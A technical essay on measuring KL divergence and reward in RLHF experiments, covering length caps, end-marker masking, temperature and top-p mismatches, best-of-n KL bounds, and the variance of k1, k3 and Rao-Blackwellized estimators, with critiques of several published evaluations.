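A maximum length leaves the probability of every generated token unchanged, so it creates no mismatch between sampling and scoring. It does change the quantity being measured, from the KL of full responses to the KL of cut-off responses. The chain rule expresses the KL as a sum over positions in which every contribution is zero or positive. A cap removes the later contributions, so the KL of cut-off responses is at most that of full responses.

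Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of ending the response at every position, and each position contributes 0.05 nats. Under a 32-token cap, the average response has 27.5 positions and the KL is 1.4 nats. Under a 1,024-token cap, the same two models give an average of almost exactly 100 positions and a KL of 5.0 nats. If the policy never ended a response before the cap, the KL values would be 1.6 and 51.2 nats. Recipes in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* use caps from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations.

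The meaning of a recommended KL range also depends on the length cap. The *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10. If every response reaches the cap, a KL of 10 nats is 0.31 nats per token at the FAQ's example cap of 32 tokens, but 0.01 at a cap of 1,024. Dividing by length does not make KL values comparable across the two caps, because tuning may change the opening of a response more or less than the rest.

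An experimenter can estimate the KL for a cap of L tokens from longer responses by summing the log-ratios of only the first L tokens, because stopping earlier doesn't change the distribution of the tokens before the stop. Responses generated with a short cap lack the tokens needed to estimate the KL for a longer one, so it is better to generate with a high cap, save the log-ratio of every token and report the KL at several lengths.

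Dropping cut-off responses is a mistake because the remaining responses come from the policy conditional on finishing within the length limit. This truncates the distribution over whole responses, much as top-p and top-k truncate the distribution over tokens. If 80% of responses finish, with a mean log-ratio of 10 nats, and the other 20% have a mean of 40, the correct average is 16 nats, but dropping the cut-off responses gives 10. The *Paper Index* includes a training option that masks cut-off completions. This may be sensible for the training loss, but the mask should not be applied to the KL average.

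### The end marker and padding

The policy samples the end marker as a token, so the marker's log-ratio belongs in the sum. Suppose that at some position the policy ends the response with probability 0.5 and the reference model with probability 0.1, and the two models otherwise agree on the relative probabilities of the tokens. The KL at that position is 0.511 nats. Code that discards the end marker keeps only the log-ratios of the responses that continue, which are negative, and returns −0.294 nats. The error matters most when tuning has changed response length, because much of the change is then in the policy's probabilities for the end marker.

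The opposite error is to add an end marker to a response that reached the length cap and then score that marker, even though the policy did not sample it. If the marker's probability at that position is 0.001 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model, scoring it adds −2.3 nats to the response's KL estimate.

The KL sum has to exclude padding, the tokens added to make all responses in a batch the same length. The FAQ in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* lists unmasked padding as a third cause of negative KL, because the policy can learn to assign very low probabilities to these tokens.

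Removing every token that matches the padding token is safe only if the end marker is a different token. Under the FAQ's recommended settings they are the same, so this would also remove the real end marker. The correct mask keeps everything up to and including the first end marker and removes the rest. Hugging Face's current PPO trainer logs the number of end markers generated, which helps to show how many responses finished before the cap. It also has an optional penalty for responses without an end marker, which encourages the policy to finish in time and so can change the KL by changing response length.

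### Measuring the full model or the deployed one

The untruncated KL(π ‖ ρ) is better for comparing training methods. To measure it, the experimenter turns off top-p, top-k and the minimum length, draws new responses, and scores them with both unmodified models. Responses saved from a truncated run cannot be reused, because weighting cannot restore tokens that the sampler never produces, although it can in principle correct for a different temperature.

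KL(q ‖ ρ) is more relevant to what users see if the deployed model uses truncation. This may be common, since *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calls top-p the default in deployed conversational systems. To measure it, the experimenter draws responses with the deployed settings, takes log q for each token from the generating software, and subtracts the unmodified reference model's log-probability. At temperature 1, adding the average summed −log Z to an existing mismatched average gives the same result. Rebuilding the kept set in separate scoring code is riskier, because a small numerical difference can exclude a borderline token that the sampler drew.

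A plot should include the untuned model with the same decoding settings, as with KL(π_T ‖ ρ). In the three-token example, truncating the reference model at p = 0.85 gives it a KL divergence of 0.051 nats per token from its untruncated form.

If both models will be deployed with top-p, their KL will often be infinite, and any finite value produced by cleaning up the infinities depends more on the code than on the models. The share of the policy's sampled tokens that fall outside the reference model's kept set is easier to interpret, and the experimenter can report it alongside KL(q ‖ ρ). A minimum length avoids this problem because it removes the same token, the end marker, from both models. Blocking that token in both before scoring gives a finite KL for that setting.

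A paper should, whichever quantity it reports, state p, k, the order in which the software applies them and temperature, both length limits, and the share of responses that reached the maximum length.

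## Reward and KL measured under different decoding settings

Measuring KL and reward at different temperatures can pair a correct KL value with the wrong reward. Suppose an experimenter measures KL(π ‖ ρ) on responses drawn at temperature 1. The developers plan to run the model at 0.7, so the experimenter averages the rewards of a second set of responses drawn at that temperature. Both numbers are correct, but together they give a point on a reward-KL plot that describes no single policy, because the KL is for π and the reward is for π_0.7.

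The fault is easiest to see in the untuned model. Its KL from itself, measured at temperature 1, is zero whatever temperature the experimenter uses for the rewards. If its responses score higher at 0.7, it appears to gain reward without any increase in KL, although sampling at 0.7 does change the distribution. For tuned models too, changing the evaluation temperature moves the point only vertically on a plot of reward against KL. An experimenter who tries several temperatures and keeps the best is optimizing the reward in a way that the measured KL doesn't reflect.

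The usual conclusions from a reward-KL plot, that one method dominates another or comes close to the maximum, require the reward and KL of the same policy. A plot that measures them under different decoding settings can still be useful to a reader who wants to know both how far training has moved the model and what users will get.

### Two methods that change places

Suppose there are three possible responses, each one token long, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. Method A produces a policy with probabilities 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, and method B produces one with 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. A mostly gives the middle response, while B mostly gives the best one but gives the worst 35% of the time.

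Policies A and B have the same three probabilities in a different order, and the reference model is uniform, so their KL is equal at every temperature. Temperature leaves a uniform reference unchanged, so KL(π_T ‖ ρ) and KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) are the same here.

| Method | KL at T = 1 | Reward at T = 1 | KL at T = 0.7 | Reward at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.275 | 0.650 | 0.391 | 0.646 |
| B | 0.275 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.680 |

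A is better at temperature 1, but B is better at 0.7 because the lower temperature moves probability from B's worst response to its best. Both rankings are correct for their own temperature. A mixed plot would put B at a KL of 0.275 and a reward of 0.680, but the policy with that reward has a KL of 0.391. With other probabilities, lowering the temperature would change the two KL values by different amounts, and the mixed plot would not show that either.

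At lower temperatures, a plot that mixes decoding settings puts B at a combination of reward and KL that no policy can achieve. In this example, the highest possible mean reward at a KL of 0.275 is 0.79. B's mean reward is 0.86 at temperature 0.3 and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, but the mixed plot would keep its KL at 0.275, which places it above the curve of maximum reward. B's actual KL at temperature 0.3 is 0.69, where the maximum reward is well above 0.86.

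### Evidence that temperature changes the reward

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* on a 3-billion-parameter language model tuned to give helpful answers. They compared four training methods: DPO; RSO, which trains on pairs chosen by rejection sampling; a multi-step version of RSO; and a version of DPO that collects new preference labels during training. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward.

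The gold reward was generally highest at a temperature of 0.7 and considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, except with RSO, where it was about as high at 1.0 as at 0.7. The result covers only four temperatures, one base model and one reward model, so 0.7 may not be the best setting for other models. But it shows that reward can rise and then fall as the temperature drops, which rules out a simple correction from one temperature to another.

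The gaps between methods also depended on temperature. The multi-step and iterative methods beat plain DPO and RSO throughout, but at lower temperatures RSO's advantage over DPO became less clear and the iterative method's lead over multi-step RSO grew. In the main results, DPO scored 2.15 and RSO 2.25. Replacing the rewards at temperature 1 with those at 0.7, while keeping the same KL values, would raise DPO's score and barely change RSO's, so the 0.10 gap could easily close or reverse.

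Xiong and colleagues probably avoided this fault by using the same decoding settings for both axes of their own reward-KL plots. They list a test temperature of 1.0 and give no separate temperature for the KL.

Sometimes there are good reasons to use two decoding settings in one project. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduces a training method that replaces each training response's reward with its quantile among the rewards of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. The derivation assumes that the reference responses come from the reference model's unmodified distribution, so Matrenok et al. sampled them at temperature 1 and top-p 1. In early experiments, a lower temperature and a smaller top-p made the reference rewards less diverse and the trained model worse.

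The evaluation sampled from a Llama model at temperature 0.6 and a Mistral model at temperature 0.7, both with top-p 0.9, as recommended for each model. These settings are fine for the main comparison, which reports rewards and win rates without plotting them against KL. A reward-KL plot would require measuring the KL under the evaluation settings or remeasuring the rewards at temperature 1 without truncation.

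Matrenok and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval, a common benchmark for chat models, does not prescribe decoding settings. For the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one group used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, while another searched over several temperatures and reported results at 0.9. A reader who takes a reward or win rate from one table and a KL from another may therefore combine measurements of two different policies without noticing.

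### A case study with best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how much can depend on an unstated temperature. Their safety task used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. The reference model was Zephyr-7B before preference tuning, and they trained a reward model of the same size on safety preferences. Their summarization task used Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter reference model and a reward model of similar size, following the setup of *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

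They varied n from 1 to 10,000 for best-of-n and ran hyperparameter sweeps for PPO and GRPO. The table gives the largest reward gain within the KL range they studied, which ends at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization. They estimated the theoretical limit from the untuned model's own responses.

| | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
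| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| PPO, best run with T = 1.0 | 1.924 | 0.145 |

The PPO sweeps include a column T with values from 0.3 to 1.0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not define T, but it is very likely the sampling temperature. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* samples at temperature 0.7, and 13 of the 15 PPO runs for summarization have T = 0.7. The GRPO sweeps have no such column.

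The best PPO run on the safety task also has T = 0.7. The main plot probably shows this run, since the stated rule was to show the runs with the highest gains among those with smooth learning curves. For summarization, the main plot leaves out the two PPO runs with the highest gains because they were noisy. The next best run, with a gain of 0.187, also has T = 0.7.

The paper does not give the temperature used for any of its KL values or for the untuned model's responses used for the limit. If those responses were drawn at temperature 1 and the PPO responses at 0.7, the PPO points and the limit would come from different settings. Some of PPO's reward gain could then come from the lower temperature, which would make PPO look better than it is. The KL could be too high or too low, depending on how the code scored the responses. These problems would not arise if every measurement used the same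 temperature.

The result may still be right despite the missing information, and the last row of the table supports it. If T is the sampling temperature and the other measurements used temperature 1, the PPO runs with T = 1.0 have no mismatch, and they also fall well below the limit. That row is weaker evidence for summarization, where it includes only one run. The GRPO results also support the result, though their temperature is unknown.

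This doubt applies less to the finding that best-of-n comes close to the limit. Best-of-n and the limit both depend on responses from the untuned model. As long as the same decoding settings produced both sets of responses, the comparison is valid for those settings, whether the temperature was 1 or 0.7.

### Where best-of-n belongs on the KL axis

A forward pass does not give the probability of a response under best-of-n, so experimenters usually take the KL from a formula:

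KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

It gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 8.21 for n = 10,000.

To derive the formula, let u be a response's quantile, the share of the model's responses with a lower reward. If no single response has a noticeable probability, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for one draw. The highest of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the log of its ratio to the single-draw density is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u under the highest draw's density is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

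Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the KL. Earlier papers had claimed that the two were always equal. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

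The quantiles also show why the formula gives an upper bound on the KL. In a real model, each response occupies an interval of u as wide as its probability. The formula gives the KL between the distributions of u, but the output shows only which interval u fell into. Merging the values of u within each interval into one outcome can lower the KL but never raise it.

For large n, the difference matters when some responses are likely enough to appear several times among the candidates. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the overestimate is less than 0.0005 nats.

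Lowering the temperature usually raises δ and can make the formula much less accurate. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at each of 50 positions. The most likely response has a probability of 0.5% at temperature 1 and 12% at 0.7. If that response also has the highest reward, a tighter bound from the same paper limits the KL of best-of-1,000 to 5.2 nats at temperature 1 and 2.1 at 0.7. The formula gives 5.9 at both temperatures.

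Beirami and colleagues turn this tighter bound into an estimator that uses the probability of each selected response, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it for their best-of-n points. For any response, the estimate lies between zero and the formula's value. Its average appears to be an upper bound on the KL, a conjecture supported by tens of thousands of numerical tests. The probability must be computed under the distribution that produced the candidates, so candidates drawn at temperature 0.7 need probabilities computed at temperature 0.7.

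#### Candidates drawn at another temperature

Both the formula and the estimator give the distance from the distribution that produced the candidates. If an experimenter draws candidates from the reference model at 0.7, the result is the distance from ρ_0.7. Plotting it as a distance from ρ requires another term.

Let q be the distribution that produces the candidates and b the best-of-n policy built from it. For any response that b can return,

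log(b/ρ) = log(b/q) + log(q/ρ).

Averaging over the selected responses gives

KL(b ‖ ρ) = KL(b ‖ q) + average of log(q/ρ).

The formula gives an upper bound on KL(b ‖ q). The extra term is the log-probability of each selected response under the candidate distribution, minus its log-probability under the unmodified reference model, averaged over the selected responses. Adding the exact extra term to this bound gives an upper bound on KL(b ‖ ρ).

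For example, the reference model from the temperature section has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at each of 50 positions. Sampling it at temperature 0.7 gives a KL of 0.58 nats from the same model at temperature 1. If the reward is unrelated to log(q/ρ), the extra term is also 0.58, and the value for best-of-16 rises from 1.84 to 2.41. With n = 1 there is no selection, but the point still belongs at 0.58 rather than zero.

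Selection can change the extra term, so an experimenter should measure it on the selected responses. The term is larger than 0.58 if the reward favors responses that the lower temperature made more likely, and smaller if the reward favors unusual responses. It can be negative, although the full KL cannot. When the term is positive, leaving it out plots best-of-n at too low a KL and makes it look better than it is.

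The same calculation covers top-p and top-k truncation. At temperature 1, the extra term is the summed −log Z from the previous section, averaged over the selected responses, so it is never negative. The calculation also works for best-of-n applied to a tuned model, where q is the tuned policy as sampled and the extra term accounts for how far tuning had already moved it. No extra term is needed if the candidates come from the reference model and the axis shows the distance from that model under the same decoding settings.

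### How to keep the two axes together

The safest procedure is to compute average reward and average KL from the same set of responses, and to calculate the KL using the probabilities of the policy that sampled them, with its decoding settings applied. Two sets drawn under identical settings would also describe one policy, but using a single set removes the risk that someone changes the settings for one and forgets the other.

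If a mixed plot already exists, the fix that takes the least compute is usually to run the reward model on the responses used to measure KL, which requires no new text. If those responses are lost, the experimenter can rescore the responses used to measure reward, as described in the temperature section.

An experimenter who also wants to show the deployed setting should plot it as a separate point. For a model deployed at temperature 0.7, the horizontal value is KL(π_0.7 ‖ ρ) and the vertical value is the mean reward at 0.7. Plotting the untuned model at 0.7 too shows how much reward comes from temperature alone. If the vertical axis shows reward gains, they should all be relative to the same baseline, such as the untuned model at temperature 1.

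A line between a model's two points then shows how KL and reward change with temperature. In the example with methods A and B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 adds 0.116 nats to the KL of each. B's reward rises by 0.055, while A's falls by 0.004.

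## Turning log-probabilities into a KL estimate

Even when the responses, log-probabilities and rewards all come from one policy, the experimenter has to choose a formula to turn the log-probabilities into a KL estimate. The common formulas have the same expected value, but they can give very different estimates on a sample of realistic size.

### Three estimators

The Monte Carlo estimator, k1, is the log-ratio of a sampled response, with hₜ again the history at position t:

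k1 = log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ).

The average of the log-ratio log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the policy's own responses is an unbiased estimate of the KL, and it needs only two log-probabilities per token. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but very negative ones are rare. Because ρ(y)/π(y) averages at most 1 over these responses, the probability of a log-ratio below −a is at most e⁻ᵃ. For a = 10, that is at most one response in 22,000, so several in a sample of a few hundred point to a mismatch between sampler and scorer.

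The k3 estimator adds a correction:

k3 = log( π/ρ ) + ρ/π − 1.

Amini and colleagues trace k3 to a 2020 note by John Schulman. It adds ρ/π − 1 to the log-ratio as a control variate, a quantity with a known average (here zero) that tends to move in the opposite direction to the log-ratio. When a draw has an unusually low log-ratio, ρ/π is large and the correction raises the value. k3 uses the same two log-probabilities as k1, and it is never negative because log z never exceeds z − 1.

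k3 is unbiased only if the policy can produce every response that the reference model can. Top-p and top-k break this condition. In the top-p example with three tokens, the truncated policy q keeps two tokens, and the reference model gives those two a total probability of 0.55. The average of ρ/q is therefore 0.55 instead of 1. k3 then averages 0.374 nats at any sample size, although KL(q ‖ ρ) is 0.824. k1 remains unbiased in this case.

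The Rao-Blackwellized estimator uses the sampled response only to supply the histories. At each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, and then it adds up the results:

RB = Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | hₜ) · log( π(v | hₜ) / ρ(v | hₜ) ),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the end marker. Rao-Blackwellization is a general statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample, in this case the history. By the chain rule, the estimator is unbiased. It is a sum of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. Amini and colleagues, who derived it for language models, found it in neither the earlier literature nor the open-source RLHF libraries.

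The table shows all three for a one-token response. As in the temperature section's example, the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the policy and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the reference model.

| Estimator | Value if token 1 is drawn | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0.085 | 0.391 |
| k3 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
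| Rao-Blackwellized | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0 |

All three have the correct mean. Here the standard deviation of k3 is about a fifth that of k1, so one draw of k3 is as precise as the average of more than 25 draws of k1. The Rao-Blackwellized value doesn't vary, since a one-token response has only one possible history. Some code also includes k2, which is half the squared log-ratio. Zhang and Ba classify it as a biased estimator of the KL value, and in this example it averages 0.080.

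The Rao-Blackwellized estimator adds little computing time. A scoring pass already produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the only extra step is a sum over the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues show that this sum doesn't change the order of the total running time, because the model's last layer takes far more computation per vocabulary entry than the sum does.

Memory can be a problem because the full distributions for a 1,000-token response from GPT-2 take about 200 megabytes per model at 32-bit precision. A program that only measures KL can process the response in pieces and keep one number per position. Training code has to hold more in memory, so Zhang and Ba developed the top-k estimator described earlier. That estimator is the log-ratio of one sampled token per position when k is zero, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator when k equals the vocabulary size.

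The Rao-Blackwellized estimator requires the full distributions of both models, so an experimenter who saved only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens has to run both models again to compute it.

### k3 on tokens and on whole responses

k1 is the same whether the code works on tokens or on whole responses, but for k3 the choice makes a large difference. The formula can take the ratio ρ/π for the whole response, or it can take the ratio for each token and add up the results, as Shah and colleagues write it:

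k3 per token = Σₜ [ log( π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ) + ρ(yₜ | hₜ) / π(yₜ | hₜ) − 1 ].

The expected value of both versions is the true KL. The next table extends the three-token example to a response of 50 positions, each with the same distributions. The true KL is then 4.26 nats.

| Estimator, one response of 50 tokens | Standard deviation, nats |
|---|---|
| k1 | 2.8 |
| k3 per token | 0.54 |
| k3 on the whole response | 111 |
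| Rao-Blackwellized | 0 |

A formula for the variance explains the gap between the two versions of k3. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between the log-ratio and the correction is −KL(π ‖ ρ) − KL(ρ ‖ π). It follows that

variance of k3 = variance of k1 + variance of ρ/π − 2 · [ KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π) ].

So k3 is less noisy than k1 only if the variance of the ratio is below twice the sum of the two divergences. In the example, the divergences grow linearly with response length, while the variance of the ratio grows exponentially because the ratio is a product over tokens. As a result, whole-response k3 is less noisy than k1 for responses of up to six tokens and noisier for longer ones.

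A large variance of this kind is easy to miss in a sample. At a KL of 4.26 nats, a typical response has a ratio of about 0.014, so its k3 value is almost 1 nat below its log-ratio. A few very rare responses with enormous ratios make up the difference. The k3 average is about 1 nat too low if the sample contains none of them, and may be far too high if it contains one.

### The experiment on film reviews

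Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2. Their reference model was a version that others had fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. They tuned it further with DPO to write positive reviews, using 5,000 examples from the IMDb training set. For each prompt, they sampled four responses and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive response in each of the six possible pairs.

They then drew 4,000 responses from the tuned model for each of 512 test prompts. To see how much an estimate from a small sample varies, they split each prompt's responses into groups of 1, 5 or 10 and computed every estimator on every group. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates in nats.

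| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz-Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These standard deviations appear to describe the average over all 512 prompts. If so, the standard deviation for a single response would be about 23 times as large, or 3.6 nats for k1. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has about half the variance of k1, so one response gives about as much precision as two with k1. This gain is modest but useful, and it takes little extra computation. Most of the remaining variation comes from the histories, which differ between responses and between prompts.

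Two other estimators gave no improvement over k1. One multiplies the k3 correction by a coefficient fitted on 1,000 samples to minimize the variance. When the ratio varies enormously, the best coefficient is close to zero, so the estimator is almost the same as k1. In the 50-token example, even the ideal coefficient would lower the variance by less than 0.1%. The other, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, counts each distinct response once and weights it by its probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. With one sample, this weight is 1, and with a few samples of long, improbable responses, it is almost the same as in a plain average.

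#### Why k3 failed

The whole-response k3 estimate had a standard deviation about 16 times that of k1, and its mean was 0.48 nats too low.

Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to rare responses in the tail of the tuned model's distribution, and the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio ρ/π. The rare responses were often negative reviews that were likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the tuned model, which made ρ/π extremely large.

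Even with perfect arithmetic, the mean could be lower because the sample is missing tail responses. On the same responses, the k3 average minus the k1 average equals the average of ρ/π minus 1. A gap of −0.48 means the ratio averaged 0.52 in their sample instead of the expected 1, so the sampled responses accounted for only about half of the reference model's probability.

The reported standard deviation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a sample that lacks the extreme ratios also understates the standard deviation. Dividing 2.54 by the square root of 4,000 gives a standard error of 0.04, which would make a gap of 0.48 far too large to be chance, but the real uncertainty may be much larger.

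The failure also depended on the prompt. Amini and colleagues plotted results for a positive, a neutral and a negative prompt separately, and k3 was especially unstable on the neutral and negative ones. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that every response is either a positive or a negative review, that the tuned model writes a negative one 0.1% of the time after any prompt, and that both models assign the same relative probabilities to the reviews within each kind. The reference model writes a negative review 5% of the time after a positive prompt and 90% of the time after a negative one.

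| Opening | True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| Negative | 2.29 | 0.29 | 28 |

For the negative opening, 100 samples contain no negative review about 90% of the time. k3 then gives 1.40 nats and k1 gives 2.30. If the samples include one negative review, k3 rises to 10.3 while k1 only falls to 2.21. Across many prompts, k3 will be somewhat too low on most and far too high on a few.

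#### What the result means for training libraries

The figure of 6.28 ± 2.54 is a poor guide to the k3 value that a training library logs, because Amini and colleagues applied k3 to the ratio of whole responses. Shah and colleagues note that training code commonly breaks the estimate into token-level terms. This avoids multiplying the token ratios together, which removes the exponential growth in variance. Shah and colleagues describe k3 as the lower-variance choice in practice, and in the 50-token example the per-token version is much less noisy than k1.

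A single position can still make per-token k3 unreliable. If the reference model gives "awful" a probability of 0.9 after "The film was" and the tuned model gives it 0.001, the numbers are the same as for the negative opening in the table, and that one position contributes a standard deviation of 28 nats. The per-token version is therefore reliable when tuning has changed each next-token distribution only moderately, but not when tuning has almost eliminated tokens that the reference model favors.

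#### Whether Rao-Blackwellization always helps

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can have a higher variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that it never does. In one counterexample, the reference model gives the two-token responses AA, AB, BA and BB a probability of 1/4 each, and tuning removes BB almost completely and leaves the other three equally likely. Each of the three then has a log-ratio of about log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, so k1 has almost no variance. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate varies much more, from 0.057 nats for a response that starts with A to 0.750 nats for one that starts with B.

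One step in the published proof wrongly treats the terms at different positions as if they came from independent responses. Terms from the same response can cancel. For BA, the log-ratio is −0.405 at the first token and +0.693 at the second. k1 adds the two, so they partly cancel, but the Rao-Blackwellized estimator replaces each with an average, which removes this cancellation. Something similar could happen if tuning makes a model avoid one class of responses and changes little else.

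The evidence for the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's advantage is therefore experimental, but it was consistent in this experiment. The estimator had the lowest standard deviation across the test prompts and on average. k1 can be computed from the same scoring pass to compare the two spreads directly.

#### Unbiased values and unbiased gradients

An unbiased KL estimator can still give a biased gradient when it is used as a training penalty. Shah and colleagues show that k1 gives the correct gradient on average when subtracted from the reward, but a gradient that averages zero when added to the loss. Per-token k3 gives a biased gradient in both places. In their on-policy runs, training collapsed with k3 in the reward but was stable with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO. According to Zhang and Ba, k3 in the loss follows the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π) at each token instead of KL(π ‖ ρ). A logged KL value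 can therefore be accurate even if the penalty followed the gradient of a different divergence.

### Estimates from reweighted reference samples

The estimators above need responses from the policy. For the curve of maximum reward there is usually no trained policy to sample from, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it from the reference model's responses. They draw n responses to a prompt and give response i, with reward Rᵢ, the weight

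wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β).

A small β puts most of the weight on the best responses. The weighted average of the rewards estimates the mean reward of the best possible policy at that β, and the KL estimate is

estimate = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ/β − log( (1/n) Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β) ).

This estimate has a ceiling that depends only on n. Taking the logarithm of the weight gives Rᵢ/β = log wᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β). Putting this into the estimate cancels the sums of exponentials and leaves

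estimate = log n + Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ = log n − H(w),

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log n. The ceiling is 2.3 nats for 10 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. If the true KL is higher, the estimate is certain to be too low. k1 has no such ceiling, because it uses the models' probabilities for each response and can return 50 nats from a single sample.

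The same identity can be used to calculate how many responses an estimate effectively depends on. A common measure of this number is the exponential of the entropy of the weights, which here equals n · exp(−estimate). With 10,000 samples, an estimate of 5 nats depends on the equivalent of about 67 responses, and an estimate of 7 nats on about 9.

#### The ceiling in published plots

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt, which puts the ceiling at 9.21 nats. Their plots end at the largest KL they measured for the theoretical limit, 9.14 nats for the safety task and 7.96 for summarization. The safety value is 0.07 nats below the ceiling, so at the end of that curve one response has almost all the weight for a typical prompt. The summarization rewards are less spread out, which may be why several responses still share the weight in that task at the smallest β, 0.01.

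They also compared curves from different sample sizes and found that with 10 or 100 samples, the curves ended too early at high KL and understated the achievable reward. They attribute this to the high variance of the exponential weights at small β. The ceiling would also end the curves early. The plotted ranges and the early endings are consistent with the ceiling, but they don't prove that it determined where the curves stop, because that also depends on the range of β.

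Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 samples are enough to trace the limit reliably. This can be true only below 6.9 nats, and about a quarter of the safety plot's horizontal axis is above that value.

The estimated limit is also too low near its right-hand end. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the best of the n responses, so the curve ends at the mean reward of best-of-n and a KL of log n. But by the formula in the previous section, the KL of best-of-n is below log n by at least (n − 1)/n, which is almost 1 nat when n is large. With 10,000 samples, best-of-n reaches that reward at 8.21 nats or less, but the estimated limit reaches it only at 9.21.

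This error makes PPO and GRPO look closer to the limit than they are, so it doesn't undermine the finding that they fall short. But it weakens the evidence about best-of-n at the highest KL values, where best-of-n may be close to the estimated limit partly because the estimate is too low.

#### Exact KL on a finite pool

The same ceiling applies in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), which studies how reward gain depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger "gold" reward model, and evaluated on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. One of their two optimization methods treats each prompt's 8,192 responses as the whole reference distribution, gives them equal probability, and then reweights them by the exponential of the trained model's reward.

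Aouad and colleagues compute the KL from the uniform distribution on each pool exactly, so this value has no sampling error. If it is used as the KL from the language model that produced the pool, it is the same estimate as before and cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.01 nats. For their other method, best-of-n with n up to 8,192, the standard formula gives a KL of at most 8.01 nats.

Their main result is that the peak of each curve, the highest gold reward at any KL, grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The ceiling affects this result only if a curve is still rising where the pool ends, in which case the true peak is higher than the recorded one. According to their theory, the best KL budget grows like log(pM), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For M = 300,000, this exceeds 9.01 nats if p is above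 about 0.03, though the theory gives the budget only approximately. If the pools cut off the peaks for the largest datasets, the peak would appear to grow more slowly, which could favor a slowly growing function such as the square root of log M. Plotting where each peak falls relative to the ceiling would show whether this happened.

### Which estimator to use

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is the best default when the experimenter can run both the policy and the reference model, because it usually has the lowest variance and needs no extra responses. k1 is worth computing too, as a check that the sampler and scorer use the same distribution. If they do, the average difference between the two estimates should be zero, within sampling error.

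This comparison can reveal the temperature mismatch described earlier. In the three-token example, with responses drawn at T = 0.5 and scored with unmodified models, k1 averages 0.262 nats per token, while the Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives the correct KL(π ‖ ρ) of 0.085. The latter is more accurate because it takes only the histories from the wrong distribution. In real text those histories still affect the result, so the experimenter should correct the mismatch instead of relying on the estimator.

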